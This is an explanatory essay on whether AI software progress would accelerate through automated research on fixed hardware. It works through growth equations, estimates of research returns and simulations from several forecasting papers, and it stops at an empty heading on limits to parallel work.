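# Does algorithmic research compound when compute is held fixed?

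## What is held fixed, what is measured and what would count as compounding

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same result with less computation or data, or a better result with the same amount. Suppose a program needs 100 units of computation to draw up an airline's timetable, and a rewrite doubles its efficiency by cutting that to 50. A second rewrite that cuts it to 25 doubles efficiency again, even though it saves half as many units as the first. The airline can now do four times as much planning on the computers it already owns.

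In 2013, Katja Grace compared gains from better algorithms with gains from better hardware over several decades in chess, Go, physics simulation and mathematical problem-solving. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, report her conclusion that the gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware. Grace suggested treating the figures as optimistic, partly because problems that see fast progress attract more notice.

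People made those improvements, but AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. This could create a loop in which better software gives more or better automated researchers on the same machines, and they improve the software again. If the loop were strong enough, AI progress would keep accelerating through software improvements alone. Eth and Davidson (2025) call this a "software intelligence explosion" in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

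Forecasters single out software because it improves quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can use an improved AI system for research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Eth and Davidson add a policy reason. Most proposals for governing AI are based on hardware, for example requiring safety tests for systems trained with more than a set amount of computation, and rapid progress on existing machines would soon make such thresholds outdated.

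### What efficiency measures

Compute efficiency is how little training computation a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new training method needs a third as much computation, the effect is like having three times as many machines. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, multiplies the efficiency gain by the physical training compute and calls the product "effective compute". In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) calculate that effective compute grows more than tenfold a year, based on physical compute in notable training runs growing about 4.5 times a year and efficiency about 3 times. If the stock of machines is fixed, effective compute grows only through gains in efficiency.

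Sample efficiency is how few training examples or interactions a system needs to reach a stated level of performance. Improving it can reduce compute efficiency. For example, a method that goes over the same small dataset many times needs fewer examples but more computation. Separately, the efficiency of running a finished model determines how many copies a given set of machines can support.

Some progress fits none of these measures. Eth and Davidson distinguish efficiency improvements, where a new system does roughly what an old one did with less computation, from capability improvements, where it does things the old one could not do or did badly. The distinction blurs in practice because a developer can use a gain in training efficiency to train a larger and more capable model. Growth models combine all improvements into one quantity, the level of software, written A. Chan and colleagues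 concede that it is unclear how A should weigh one kind of improvement against another. Most of the evidence concerns efficiency because that is the kind of improvement researchers can measure.

### Three uses of compute

An AI company uses its compute for training, experiments and inference. Training produces the model it releases. Experiments test research ideas, often on small models, before a full training run. Inference, which means running finished models, serves customers' requests and the company's own use, including any automated research.

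Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs for released models made up 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its rival MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These figures measure spending, and experiments could account for a smaller share of computing operations because they tend to leave machines idle more often than final runs do.

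Holding compute fixed means assuming that the total stock of hardware for all three uses does not grow, which constrains each use differently.

- For training, the largest run can no longer grow in physical operations unless it takes longer or takes machines from other work. A better model has to come mainly from better methods or better data.
- For experiments, a team can run many small tests or a few large ones, but it cannot have more of both until the tests themselves get cheaper. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how easily research labour can replace experiment compute. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps the pace of research however many researchers there are.
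- For running models, the machine-hours are fixed but the number of automated researchers is not. Halve the computation that one of them needs and the same machines run two.

A company can still change how it splits its compute between uses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. If a company in that position stopped serving customers, it could raise its research compute by about 50%, which is a little over half a doubling, but it could do this only once. A burst of progress after such a move would be weak evidence that software can keep accelerating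 by itself.

Papers that hold compute fixed differ in which compute they fix and why. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models only the inference compute that runs automated researchers, and warns that his results do not cover shortages of training or experiment compute. He holds hardware fixed because it is unlikely to join the feedback loop on the short timescales at issue. Eth and Davidson expect hardware to keep growing, but hold it constant to see what software could do alone. So a finding that progress stalls on fixed hardware would not rule out acceleration if hardware keeps growing.

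### Three growth paths

The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. The table shows three paths along which efficiency doubles three times, an eightfold gain.

| Path | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time to an eightfold gain | Yearly growth during the third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 36 months | 2.0 times |
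| Shrinking | 12 months | 9 months | 6.75 months | 27.75 months | 3.4 times |
| Lengthening | 12 months | 15 months | 18.75 months | 45.75 months | 1.6 times |

The constant path is exponential growth, like that of a savings account at a fixed interest rate. Bankers call that compounding, but the claim about AI research is stronger. Progress on fixed hardware counts as compounding here only if each doubling takes less time than the last, as in the shrinking row.

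A steep curve does not establish this, because all three paths bend upwards on an ordinary graph, including the one with lengthening doubling times. If efficiency starts at 1, the first doubling on that path adds 1 unit in 12 months and the third adds 4 units in 18.75 months, so the monthly gain more than doubles even though the proportional growth rate falls. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling has the same height, the path with constant doubling times is a straight line, the one with shrinking times curves upwards and the one with lengthening times flattens.

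Fast progress does not establish compounding either. Efficiency that triples every year doubles about every 7.6 months, but if it was already tripling every year a decade ago, the doubling time has not shortened.

It is nearly impossible to tell the paths apart from a short record. After two doublings the constant path has taken 24 months and the shrinking path 21, and the data on AI are far too rough to resolve a three-month gap. The error bars on the estimates of yearly efficiency growth in language-model pre-training that Epoch AI collected run from about 1.1 times to 300 times. A single speed-up is also not enough to count as compounding. If a new coding assistant cuts the doubling time from 12 months to 9, and it then stays at 9, research is faster but growth is exponential again. Tadepalli's formal definition of a software intelligence explosion excludes this case because it requires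 the growth rate to keep rising as the technology improves, with both the physical compute and the number of human researchers fixed.

If the doubling times in the shrinking row kept falling in the same way, they would add up to 48 months (12 + 9 + 6.75 and so on), so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, since some limit would stop it first. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. For example, doubling times of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, which are 12 divided by 1, 2, 3 and 4, keep shrinking as the sequence continues, but their sum grows without limit. Shrinking doubling times are therefore evidence of acceleration, but they don't by themselves show that growth would become infinite in a finite time.

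### How the loop would work

If a fixed set of machines runs 1,000 automated researchers, and they take 12 months to double the efficiency with which such researchers run, the same machines can then run 2,000. The 2,000 would finish the next doubling in 6 months if it took the same amount of work, but it will probably take more, because researchers find the easy improvements first. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 9 months and the third 6.75, as in the shrinking row of the table. If the work doubles each time, the interval stays at 12 months. If it grows 2.5 times, the intervals lengthen to 15 and 18.75 months. The intervals shrink only if the number of researchers grows by a larger factor than the work needed for the next doubling.

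In economists' notation, effective research labour, E, is the amount of research work that humans and AI systems do, measured in equivalent human researchers. λ (lambda) is how strongly the pace of progress responds to more research labour at a given moment; it falls below 1 when extra researchers duplicate each other's work. β (beta) is how much harder further progress becomes as the level of software, A, rises. Most of this literature uses the equation dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ, where c is a constant. In this equation, the outcome under full automation depends on the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Doubling times shrink if r is above 1 and lengthen if it is below 1. If extra researchers never duplicate work, the three rows of the table correspond to an r of 1 for the constant path, about 1.7 for the shrinking one and about 0.76 for the lengthening one. Chan and colleagues, using published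 estimates for three fields of AI research, calculate a case in which each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last, almost the same as in the shrinking row.

The imagined company made its researchers more efficient to run, so it could run more of them. Published estimates of r for AI research mostly rest on training efficiency instead, and better training efficiency yields a more capable model, not more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that a given gain in capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, but call this assumption questionable. Tadepalli doubts that more copies can make up for lower quality at all. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If he is right, E can grow more slowly than the number of running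 copies. E could also grow faster than that number if a modest gain in ability is worth a great many copies.

### Why past records cannot show the loop directly

Humans did nearly all the research behind the existing records, so those records contain no period in which the software supplied its own researchers. The number of human researchers also grew. Ord traces the standard equation to the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 explained steady technological growth as the result of a rising population offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With a constant population, Jones's equation does not allow even exponential growth. Progress that forms a straight line on a logarithmic graph could therefore still slow as soon as hiring stopped.

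The usual correction is to compare growth in output with growth in effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when both grow at steady rates, the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years, the return appears to be 2, which is above the threshold.

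But the compute available to researchers was growing too. Cunningham and colleagues count experiment compute and the inference compute used in research as inputs alongside people, and weight the growth of each by its share of spending. Suppose, in the same example, that experiment compute doubled every six months and that the budget was split evenly between experiment compute and staff. Effort then grew by 1.25 doublings a year, and the return falls from 2 to 0.8. The same record of progress now leads to a forecast of lengthening intervals instead of shrinking ones. Even 0.8 is too high for the case of fixed hardware, because it is the return when all the inputs grow together.

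No leading AI company has recently done its research with a fixed amount of compute, and compute has grown enough for this to matter. Anthropic's compute bill rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to figures in Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

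Rerunning old and new programs on the same computer holds fixed the hardware used to measure an improvement, but not the hardware researchers used to find it. That hardware may have been a hundred times more powerful than anything their predecessors had.

Growing compute also affects the measurements through scale-dependent improvements, which are changes of method that help more as the amount of computation increases. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, switching to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, multiplied efficiency by about 6 at a very small scale and by 26 at a scale thirty times larger. As researchers use more compute, the gain from such a change grows and looks like continuing software progress, even if nobody has had a new idea since. Chan and colleagues conclude that estimates of r from a period of rapidly growing compute are probably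 too high for a period without such growth.

Counting researchers is also hard. One common proxy is the number of distinct authors who publish in a field. This count can be too low or too high, because a narrow definition of the field leaves out people elsewhere whose work drove progress, and a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. Even when the counts are good, simply dividing one growth rate by the other can mislead. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) had its best data in computer chess, and found that this method probably overstates the returns there by a substantial margin.

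## The growth model in which doubling times shrink

The idea that machines could speed up their own improvement is decades older than the data on algorithmic progress. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument has no growth equation, and it applies whether the better machine has faster hardware or better software.

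Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put the idea into equations. He assumed that human computer scientists were doubling the computing power a dollar buys every four years, and that the pace was proportional to the size of the research community, counting machines as members. Once the machines matched the human community, a doubling would take two years instead of four. As machines got cheaper, a constant yearly budget would add more of them each year, so the community would grow at an increasing rate. In his equations, the community's size becomes infinite at a finite date, which he called the "infinity point".

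The date of the infinity point depends surprisingly little on the budget. If a year's spending can buy, at the starting price, research capacity equal to that of the whole human community, the infinity point comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Solomonoff assumed spending of $10 million a year, which gives the 11-year figure. He did not expect an actual infinity, writing that infinities in science usually show where equations break down, but he thought the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

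Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a simpler version in a mailing-list post, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996). In it, computing power doubles every two years while humans do the research. If the researchers run on the computers, each doubling still takes two years of their subjective time, but they think twice as fast after each one. In calendar time, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, and the infinite series adds up to four years.

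Yudkowsky was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky argued that computers that speed up their own designers would outpace any increase in difficulty. Hanson (1996) pointed out in reply that computer power is not the same as smartness. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), Yudkowsky described the halving intervals as an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible scenario, partly because nothing justified assuming the doublings would go on forever.

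In Solomonoff's model, a constant budget buys a growing stock of ever cheaper machines, and in Yudkowsky's, researchers speed up because their chips get faster. Both models assume that every doubling takes the same amount of research. The present model instead holds the stock of machines fixed and lets improvements become harder to find.

### From the Jones equation to the ratio of doubling times

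The derivation starts from the Jones equation:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of software:

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(−β) × E^λ

If the level of software doubles while the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(−β), so it halves when β is 1. If the number of researchers doubles while the level of software stays the same, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^λ. With human researchers, E depends on hiring.

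Full automation makes E depend on A. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* measures A as the number of human-equivalent research hours that a given amount of computation yields. Total research labour is then A multiplied by the stock of compute, so if that stock is fixed, E = k × A for a constant k. Ord notes that Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec had made the same link much earlier, in equations where AI labour speeds up the improvement of chips.

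Putting k × A in place of E gives:

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now depends on A alone. Each time A doubles, the extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^λ and the greater difficulty multiplies it by 2^(−β). Together, they multiply it by 2^(λ−β).

To see what this does to doubling times, compare the climb from A = 1 to A = 2 with the climb from A = 2 to A = 4. At each point of the climb from 2 to 4, the software is twice as good as at the matching point of the climb from 1 to 2, so the growth rate is 2^(λ−β) times as high. Both climbs are a single doubling, so the later one takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long. The same comparison works for every later pair of doublings:

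next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(−(λ−β))

Yudkowsky's halving intervals are a special case. He assumed that researchers who think twice as fast make progress twice as fast, so λ is 1, and that doublings never get harder, so β is 0. The formula then gives a ratio of one half. Hanson's objection corresponds to a β greater than λ.

Since r is λ/β, the sign of λ − β depends on whether r is above or below 1.

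If r is above 1, each doubling time is a fixed fraction of the last, so the level of software reaches infinity at a definite date. This is called hyperbolic growth. The growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before that date, so it has doubled when half the time remains and is ten times its starting value when a tenth remains.

If r is exactly 1, the extra researchers offset the extra difficulty and growth is exponential. That would be a coincidence, so the model almost always predicts either acceleration or deceleration.

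If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. In the model, A still grows without limit, but only as a power of time. If β − λ is 0.2, for example, A eventually grows in proportion to the fifth power of time. Epoch AI calls the accelerating outcome "foom" and the decelerating one "fizzle", names it borrows from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. "Fizzle" may mislead, because software can improve many times over before the slowdown becomes obvious.

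### A worked example

The supplement to the paper by Chan and colleagues includes the case in which each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Averaging the estimates for their three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β) = 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 1/1.31, or 76%, as long.

They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on an estimate of how quickly software improvements are already raising training efficiency. For the growth rate to increase tenfold, software must double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5. They round this up to nine doublings and add up the intervals:

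4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then software is 512 times better than at the start, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues stop the sum there, but the infinite series adds up to 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. The model therefore puts infinitely many doublings into the two months after the tenfold mark. The twentieth doubling would take about 19 hours. The pattern has to break before month 19, and the equation doesn't show what will break it or when. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because progress will run into computational and physical limits. Their 17-month figure could still be about right if that happens after 12 doublings, but if it happens after three, the growth rate peaks at a little over twice its starting value.

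The result also depends heavily on r. Suppose β stays at 1.01 but r is 0.8, so λ is 0.808. Each doubling then takes 2^0.202 times as long as the last, or about 15% longer. The table shows the total months elapsed after each number of doublings, with a first doubling of 4.5 months in every column.

| Doublings completed | Level of software | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
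| 3 | 8 times | 10.6 months | 13.5 months | 15.6 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 14.1 months | 22.5 months | 30.4 months |
| 7 | 128 times | 16.1 months | 31.5 months | 49.8 months |
| 9 | 512 times | 17.3 months | 40.5 months | 75.6 months |

Nine doublings take about 17 months with an r of 1.39 and about 76 months with an r of 0.8. The estimates behind the example are too uncertain to determine which value of r is right. Chan and colleagues' 90% interval for r includes 0.8 in two of the three fields.

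The pace of the acceleration depends on λ as well as r, even if r is known exactly. The exponent λ − β equals λ × (1 − 1/r), so for a given r, doubling times shrink more slowly when λ is smaller. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 0.6, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last instead of 76%. Progress then reaches ten times its starting pace after about 37 months, when software is roughly a million times better than at the start. With a λ of 0.3, reaching that pace takes about six years.

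This matters because a λ of 1.40 is unusually high. Doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. In Jones's theory, as Ord describes it, duplicated work and the need to coordinate keep λ at or below 1. But in the afterthoughts to his paper, Solomonoff expected the parts of a large intelligent machine to share information far better than human colleagues can, so that making the machine n times larger would raise its scientific output by much more than n times. The estimates that Chan and colleagues average, though, come from human researchers, who don't have this advantage.

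### What the derivation assumes

The formula for successive doubling times needs all of the following.

- AI systems do all the research. If some tasks still need people, E does not grow in proportion to A, because the supply of people is fixed.
- Research labour is proportional to the level of software. Suppose instead that each doubling of software multiplies E by some smaller factor. With Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β, doubling times still shrink if the factor is above about 1.65, but lengthen if it is below that.
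- λ and β stay constant while software improves hundreds of times over. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have checked equations of this type only against growth of a few percent a year.
- Compute and data play no part in research, except that compute runs the researchers. If experiment compute carried half the weight in producing progress and did not grow, the effective λ in the example would be 0.70. With β still at 1.01, each doubling would take about 24% longer than the last.
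- Every improvement goes to work at once. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, but the fourth doubling in their example takes only two.

Most of these assumptions make acceleration look easier than it would be. The fixed stock of compute is an important exception, because more machines would run more AI researchers. The worked example also makes progress look slower than it would be, because it starts at today's pace, as though replacing the whole research staff with AI systems had no immediate effect.

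Chan and colleagues' estimate of the automated workforce suggests a large immediate effect. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that amounts to a researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, whereas leading AI companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be about ten times too high or too low, and they assume that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's models.

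With λ at 1.40, the Jones equation implies that a thousandfold increase in research labour would immediately make progress about 16,000 times faster, which is not credible. Either λ falls well below 1 when labour grows that much, or shortages of something else limit progress.

### A simulation with an initial jump and a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden treat the jump separately in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They simulate progress, with compute held constant, from the moment when an AI company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. This replacement raises research labour 900-fold.

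Each step of the simulation doubles the level of software, adds the time the doubling took, and uses the ratio formula to calculate the length of the next doubling. The simulation differs from the simple model in two ways. First, progress depends on experiment compute as well as labour, with equal weight on each in the central case. Since compute does not grow, this halves the effective λ from 0.6 to 0.3. Second, there is a ceiling on how good software can become. Each doubling lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the ceiling and progress stops.

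Davidson and Houlden are uncertain about every input, so they run the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort at the start (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effective λ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

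Davidson and Houlden base their figures for the initial speed-up mainly on surveys of researchers and rough calculations. Five AI researchers were asked directly how much faster AI progress would become. They answered from 2 to 20 times, and the average implies a 10-fold speed-up in software. Their separate estimates for each source of the speed-up implied a figure of 28, and a simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 as their middle value, lower than all three estimates, partly because weaker AI systems would probably have made many of the easy improvements before full automation.

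They base the starting value of r on past progress in image recognition, adjusted several times by judgement. The ceiling involves even more guesswork. They suppose the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 operations to train, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a 10,000-fold improvement. They believe software could become much more efficient than the brain, for example by learning from better material or sharing what it learns directly between copies. They put the ceiling between a million and 10^16 times the starting efficiency. By comparison, the largest past gain they mention is a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model to match GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They also cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last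 beyond a single tenfold gain.

Davidson and Houlden express their results in years of total AI progress at the recent rate, from software and compute combined. They assume that each has contributed half, so software alone must make six years of its usual progress to produce three years of total progress. They estimate a probability of about 60% that more than three years of total progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT.

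Those one-year figures depend mainly on the size of the initial speed-up, not on shrinking doubling times. To fit three years of total progress into one, software has to improve six times as fast as usual on average. Suppose there were no feedback and the initial speed-up stayed constant for a year. The speed-up ranges from 2 to 32, with each doubling equally likely, so it would exceed 6 in about 60% of runs and 20, which is enough for ten years of progress, in about 17%. The full simulation gives nearly the same results, 57% and 18% before rounding, because over a year the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out.

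Feedback makes more difference over shorter periods. The simulation gives a 41% chance of at least three years of progress in four months. A constant speed-up would have to exceed 18 to achieve this, and only about 21% of runs start that fast. The chance of ten years of progress in four months is 12%. No constant speed-up within the range would be enough for that, so every run that achieves it must have accelerated after the initial jump.

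With the middle value for every input, the acceleration is slight. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently been doubling every three months, so the first doubling after automation takes about 11 days. The second is only about 3% shorter than the first, compared with 24% in Chan and colleagues' example. r falls from 1.2 to 1 within the first sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the ceiling, and after that the doubling times lengthen.

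Davidson and Houlden also tried letting AI speed up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one barely changed, at 59%, but the chance of fitting ten years into one rose from 18% to 32%. They attribute the rise to changes in the inputs. The gradual version begins earlier, when more easy improvements remain, so they raised the middle value of r from 1.2 to 1.7 and moved the ceiling three years further away.

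## What the simple model leaves out: human-only tasks, delays, limits on parallel work and ceilings

In the simple model, AI systems do all the research, and research labour grows in proportion to the level of software. At present, people still do part of the work. If each AI system needs less compute to run, more of them can do research at once. Better training also produces more capable systems, which can take over tasks that only people could do before.

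### Efficiency, capability and human-only tasks

Tadepalli models the two effects separately. In his model, a fixed number of people, L, and a fixed stock of inference compute divide a range of research tasks between them. Two things improve as the level of AI technology, A, rises:

- Efficiency is the output that a unit of compute yields on tasks AI can already do. It grows as A^η. Multiplying it by the stock of compute gives the size of the AI workforce in researcher-equivalents.
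- Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all. The share left to people shrinks as A^(−μ), so it keeps getting smaller but never reaches zero.

Research needs every task, so a surplus of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Tadepalli describes this with an elasticity of substitution between tasks, which he sets at 0.61. This elasticity, σₜ, is different from σ, which concerns research labour and experiment compute.

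Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute to run the equivalent of 4,000 more. Its output cannot exceed that of 5,000 researchers, however many tasks AI learns to do, because new skills do not enlarge the workforce. If people still have to do half the tasks, running more AI copies cannot raise output above that of about 5,900 researchers. This second limit is L × (human-only share)^(−1/(1−σₜ)), so each halving of the human-only share multiplies the limit by about 5.9.

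Tadepalli's main result is that acceleration depends on the smaller of two returns:

r_E = λη/β and r_C = λμ/((1−σₜ)β)

The efficiency return, r_E, compares growth in the AI workforce with the rising difficulty of research. The capability return, r_C, compares growth in the limit set by human-only tasks with that same difficulty. In the long run, doubling times shrink only if both returns are above 1. If only r_E is above 1, the AI workforce grows quickly but has to wait for people to finish the human-only tasks. If only r_C is above 1, AI can do more and more of the tasks, but the AI workforce has to be spread across all of them and grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty.

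Tadepalli estimates r_E by comparing recent growth in efficiency on a fixed set of tasks, about 2.51 times a year, with growth in research staff, about 2.36 times a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two figures is 1.07. If extra researchers never duplicate each other's work, an r of 1.07 means that each doubling of efficiency takes only about 4% less time than the last.

To estimate r_C, Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work still done by people. Together these figures give an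 r_C of 3.45.

He then drew all the inputs at random from ranges that span the published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, but he warns against reading that figure as a probability. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them. The rate of efficiency growth alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. No draw in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced sustained acceleration, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

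The capability estimate is probably the more fragile of the two, because it relies on METR's tasks as a guide to AI research in general. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, so a system could reach it and still lack creativity or the ability to learn continually. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that AI agents will do well at improving a single score, such as a model's test error, but says the best researchers make many ideas work together, which is a very different skill. For capability to replace efficiency as the bottleneck, these limitations would have to reduce r_C to less than a third of Tadepalli's estimate.

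Full automation would remove the capability condition, since no task would be left to people. The remaining condition, r_E above 1, held in 56% of Tadepalli's draws, so human-only tasks lower the share of accelerating draws by only seven percentage points, to 49%. The model may also give capability too little weight. If an AI system became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would represent this only as an efficiency gain on that one task.

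### Links to other technologies

Better software can also speed up research in other fields, which may then speed up software progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two such loops. In the technological loop, advances in one field make research in others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an explosion requires each dollar the economy spends on running AI models to ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

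In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough, a condition that resembles Tadepalli's condition on capability. Chan and colleagues caution that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow research.

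Much of this mechanism depends on hardware. If the stock of machines is fixed, a company cannot spend its extra income on more machines or install better-designed chips. Other fields could still contribute ideas, and money could still pay for data or staff, but the main remaining feedback loop is the one within software.

When r is 0.8 (λ = 0.808, β = 1.01), each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last on fixed hardware. If the stock of compute grows by 19% during each software doubling, the additional researchers offset the growing difficulty and doubling times stay constant. With doublings of 4.5 months, that requires compute to grow by about 59% a year, far less than the 4.5-fold yearly growth in physical compute for notable training runs. Hardware growth between these two rates could therefore accelerate software progress that would slow down on fixed hardware.

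Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* reaches a similar view by judgement. It puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. Fixing the hardware therefore removes the two loops it rates most likely to sustain acceleration. The piece gives only qualitative explanations for these numbers, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

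### The time between rounds of research

The simple model assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately, and the worked example's 19-hour doubling time depends on that assumption. In practice, AI systems have to produce a better successor before it can start on the next improvement. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time. It might be decades for a new way of making chips, months for a new method of training models from scratch, or seconds for a change to the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions.

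Ord replaces the continuous equation with one that moves in steps, A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n), where n counts the rounds and f gives the improvement from each. He then lets the length of a round vary. There are three main cases:

- If the generation time is constant, or cannot fall below some minimum, the level of software stays finite at every date. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last.
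- If the generation time falls towards zero but too slowly, for example in proportion to 1/n, the total time still grows without limit, so the level of software again stays finite.
- If it falls quickly enough, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Rounds that start at three months and get 10% shorter each time add up to 30 months. The level of software then becomes infinite by that date even if every round adds only the same fixed amount.

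The doubling time equals the generation time divided by the number of doublings gained in that round. Suppose each round yields one doubling and ends with a three-month training run. As in the earlier example, research for the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and research for each later doubling takes 76% as long as for the one before.

| Doubling | Research | Training | Doubling time | Total elapsed |
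|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 months | 3 months | 7.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 3 | 2.6 months | 3 months | 5.6 months | 19.6 months |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 29.1 months |
| 7 | 0.9 months | 3 months | 3.9 months | 37.1 months |
| 9 | 0.5 months | 3 months | 3.5 months | 44.3 months |

Nine doublings take about 44 months instead of 17. The doubling time keeps falling but never gets below three months, so growth accelerates less and less as it approaches a steady rate of 16 times a year.

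Three months is the minimum doubling time only if each round yields a single doubling. If researchers keep finding improvements while a model trains, the next model can include all of them, and a later round may bring two or more doublings. Suppose a new run starts every three months and uses the methods known on its first day. With the same starting pace and the same λ and β, the Jones equation then gives nine doublings in about 40 months, and the doubling time drops below three months only in the fourth year. So a fixed training time greatly delays acceleration but doesn't necessarily end it.

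Post-training, which means further training of a finished model, could avoid the delay of retraining from scratch, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. Ord is doubtful about the fastest loops, in which an AI system repeatedly redesigns its own tools. Such a system might make some progress, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

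Training runs could also get shorter. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that speed up the training of their successors, so that each generation would take less time than the last. A company that halves the computation needed for a given model can train it in half the time on the same machines, or keep the run at three months and train a better model, but it cannot get the full benefit of both. Ord expects training times to reach some minimum in any case.

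On the path Ord finds most plausible, progress is exponential while people do the research, then accelerates as AI systems take over and cut the generation time. Once the generation time stops falling, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and finally levels off near a ceiling. Ord adds that the slowdown would not make the process safe, because even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

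### Limits on parallel work

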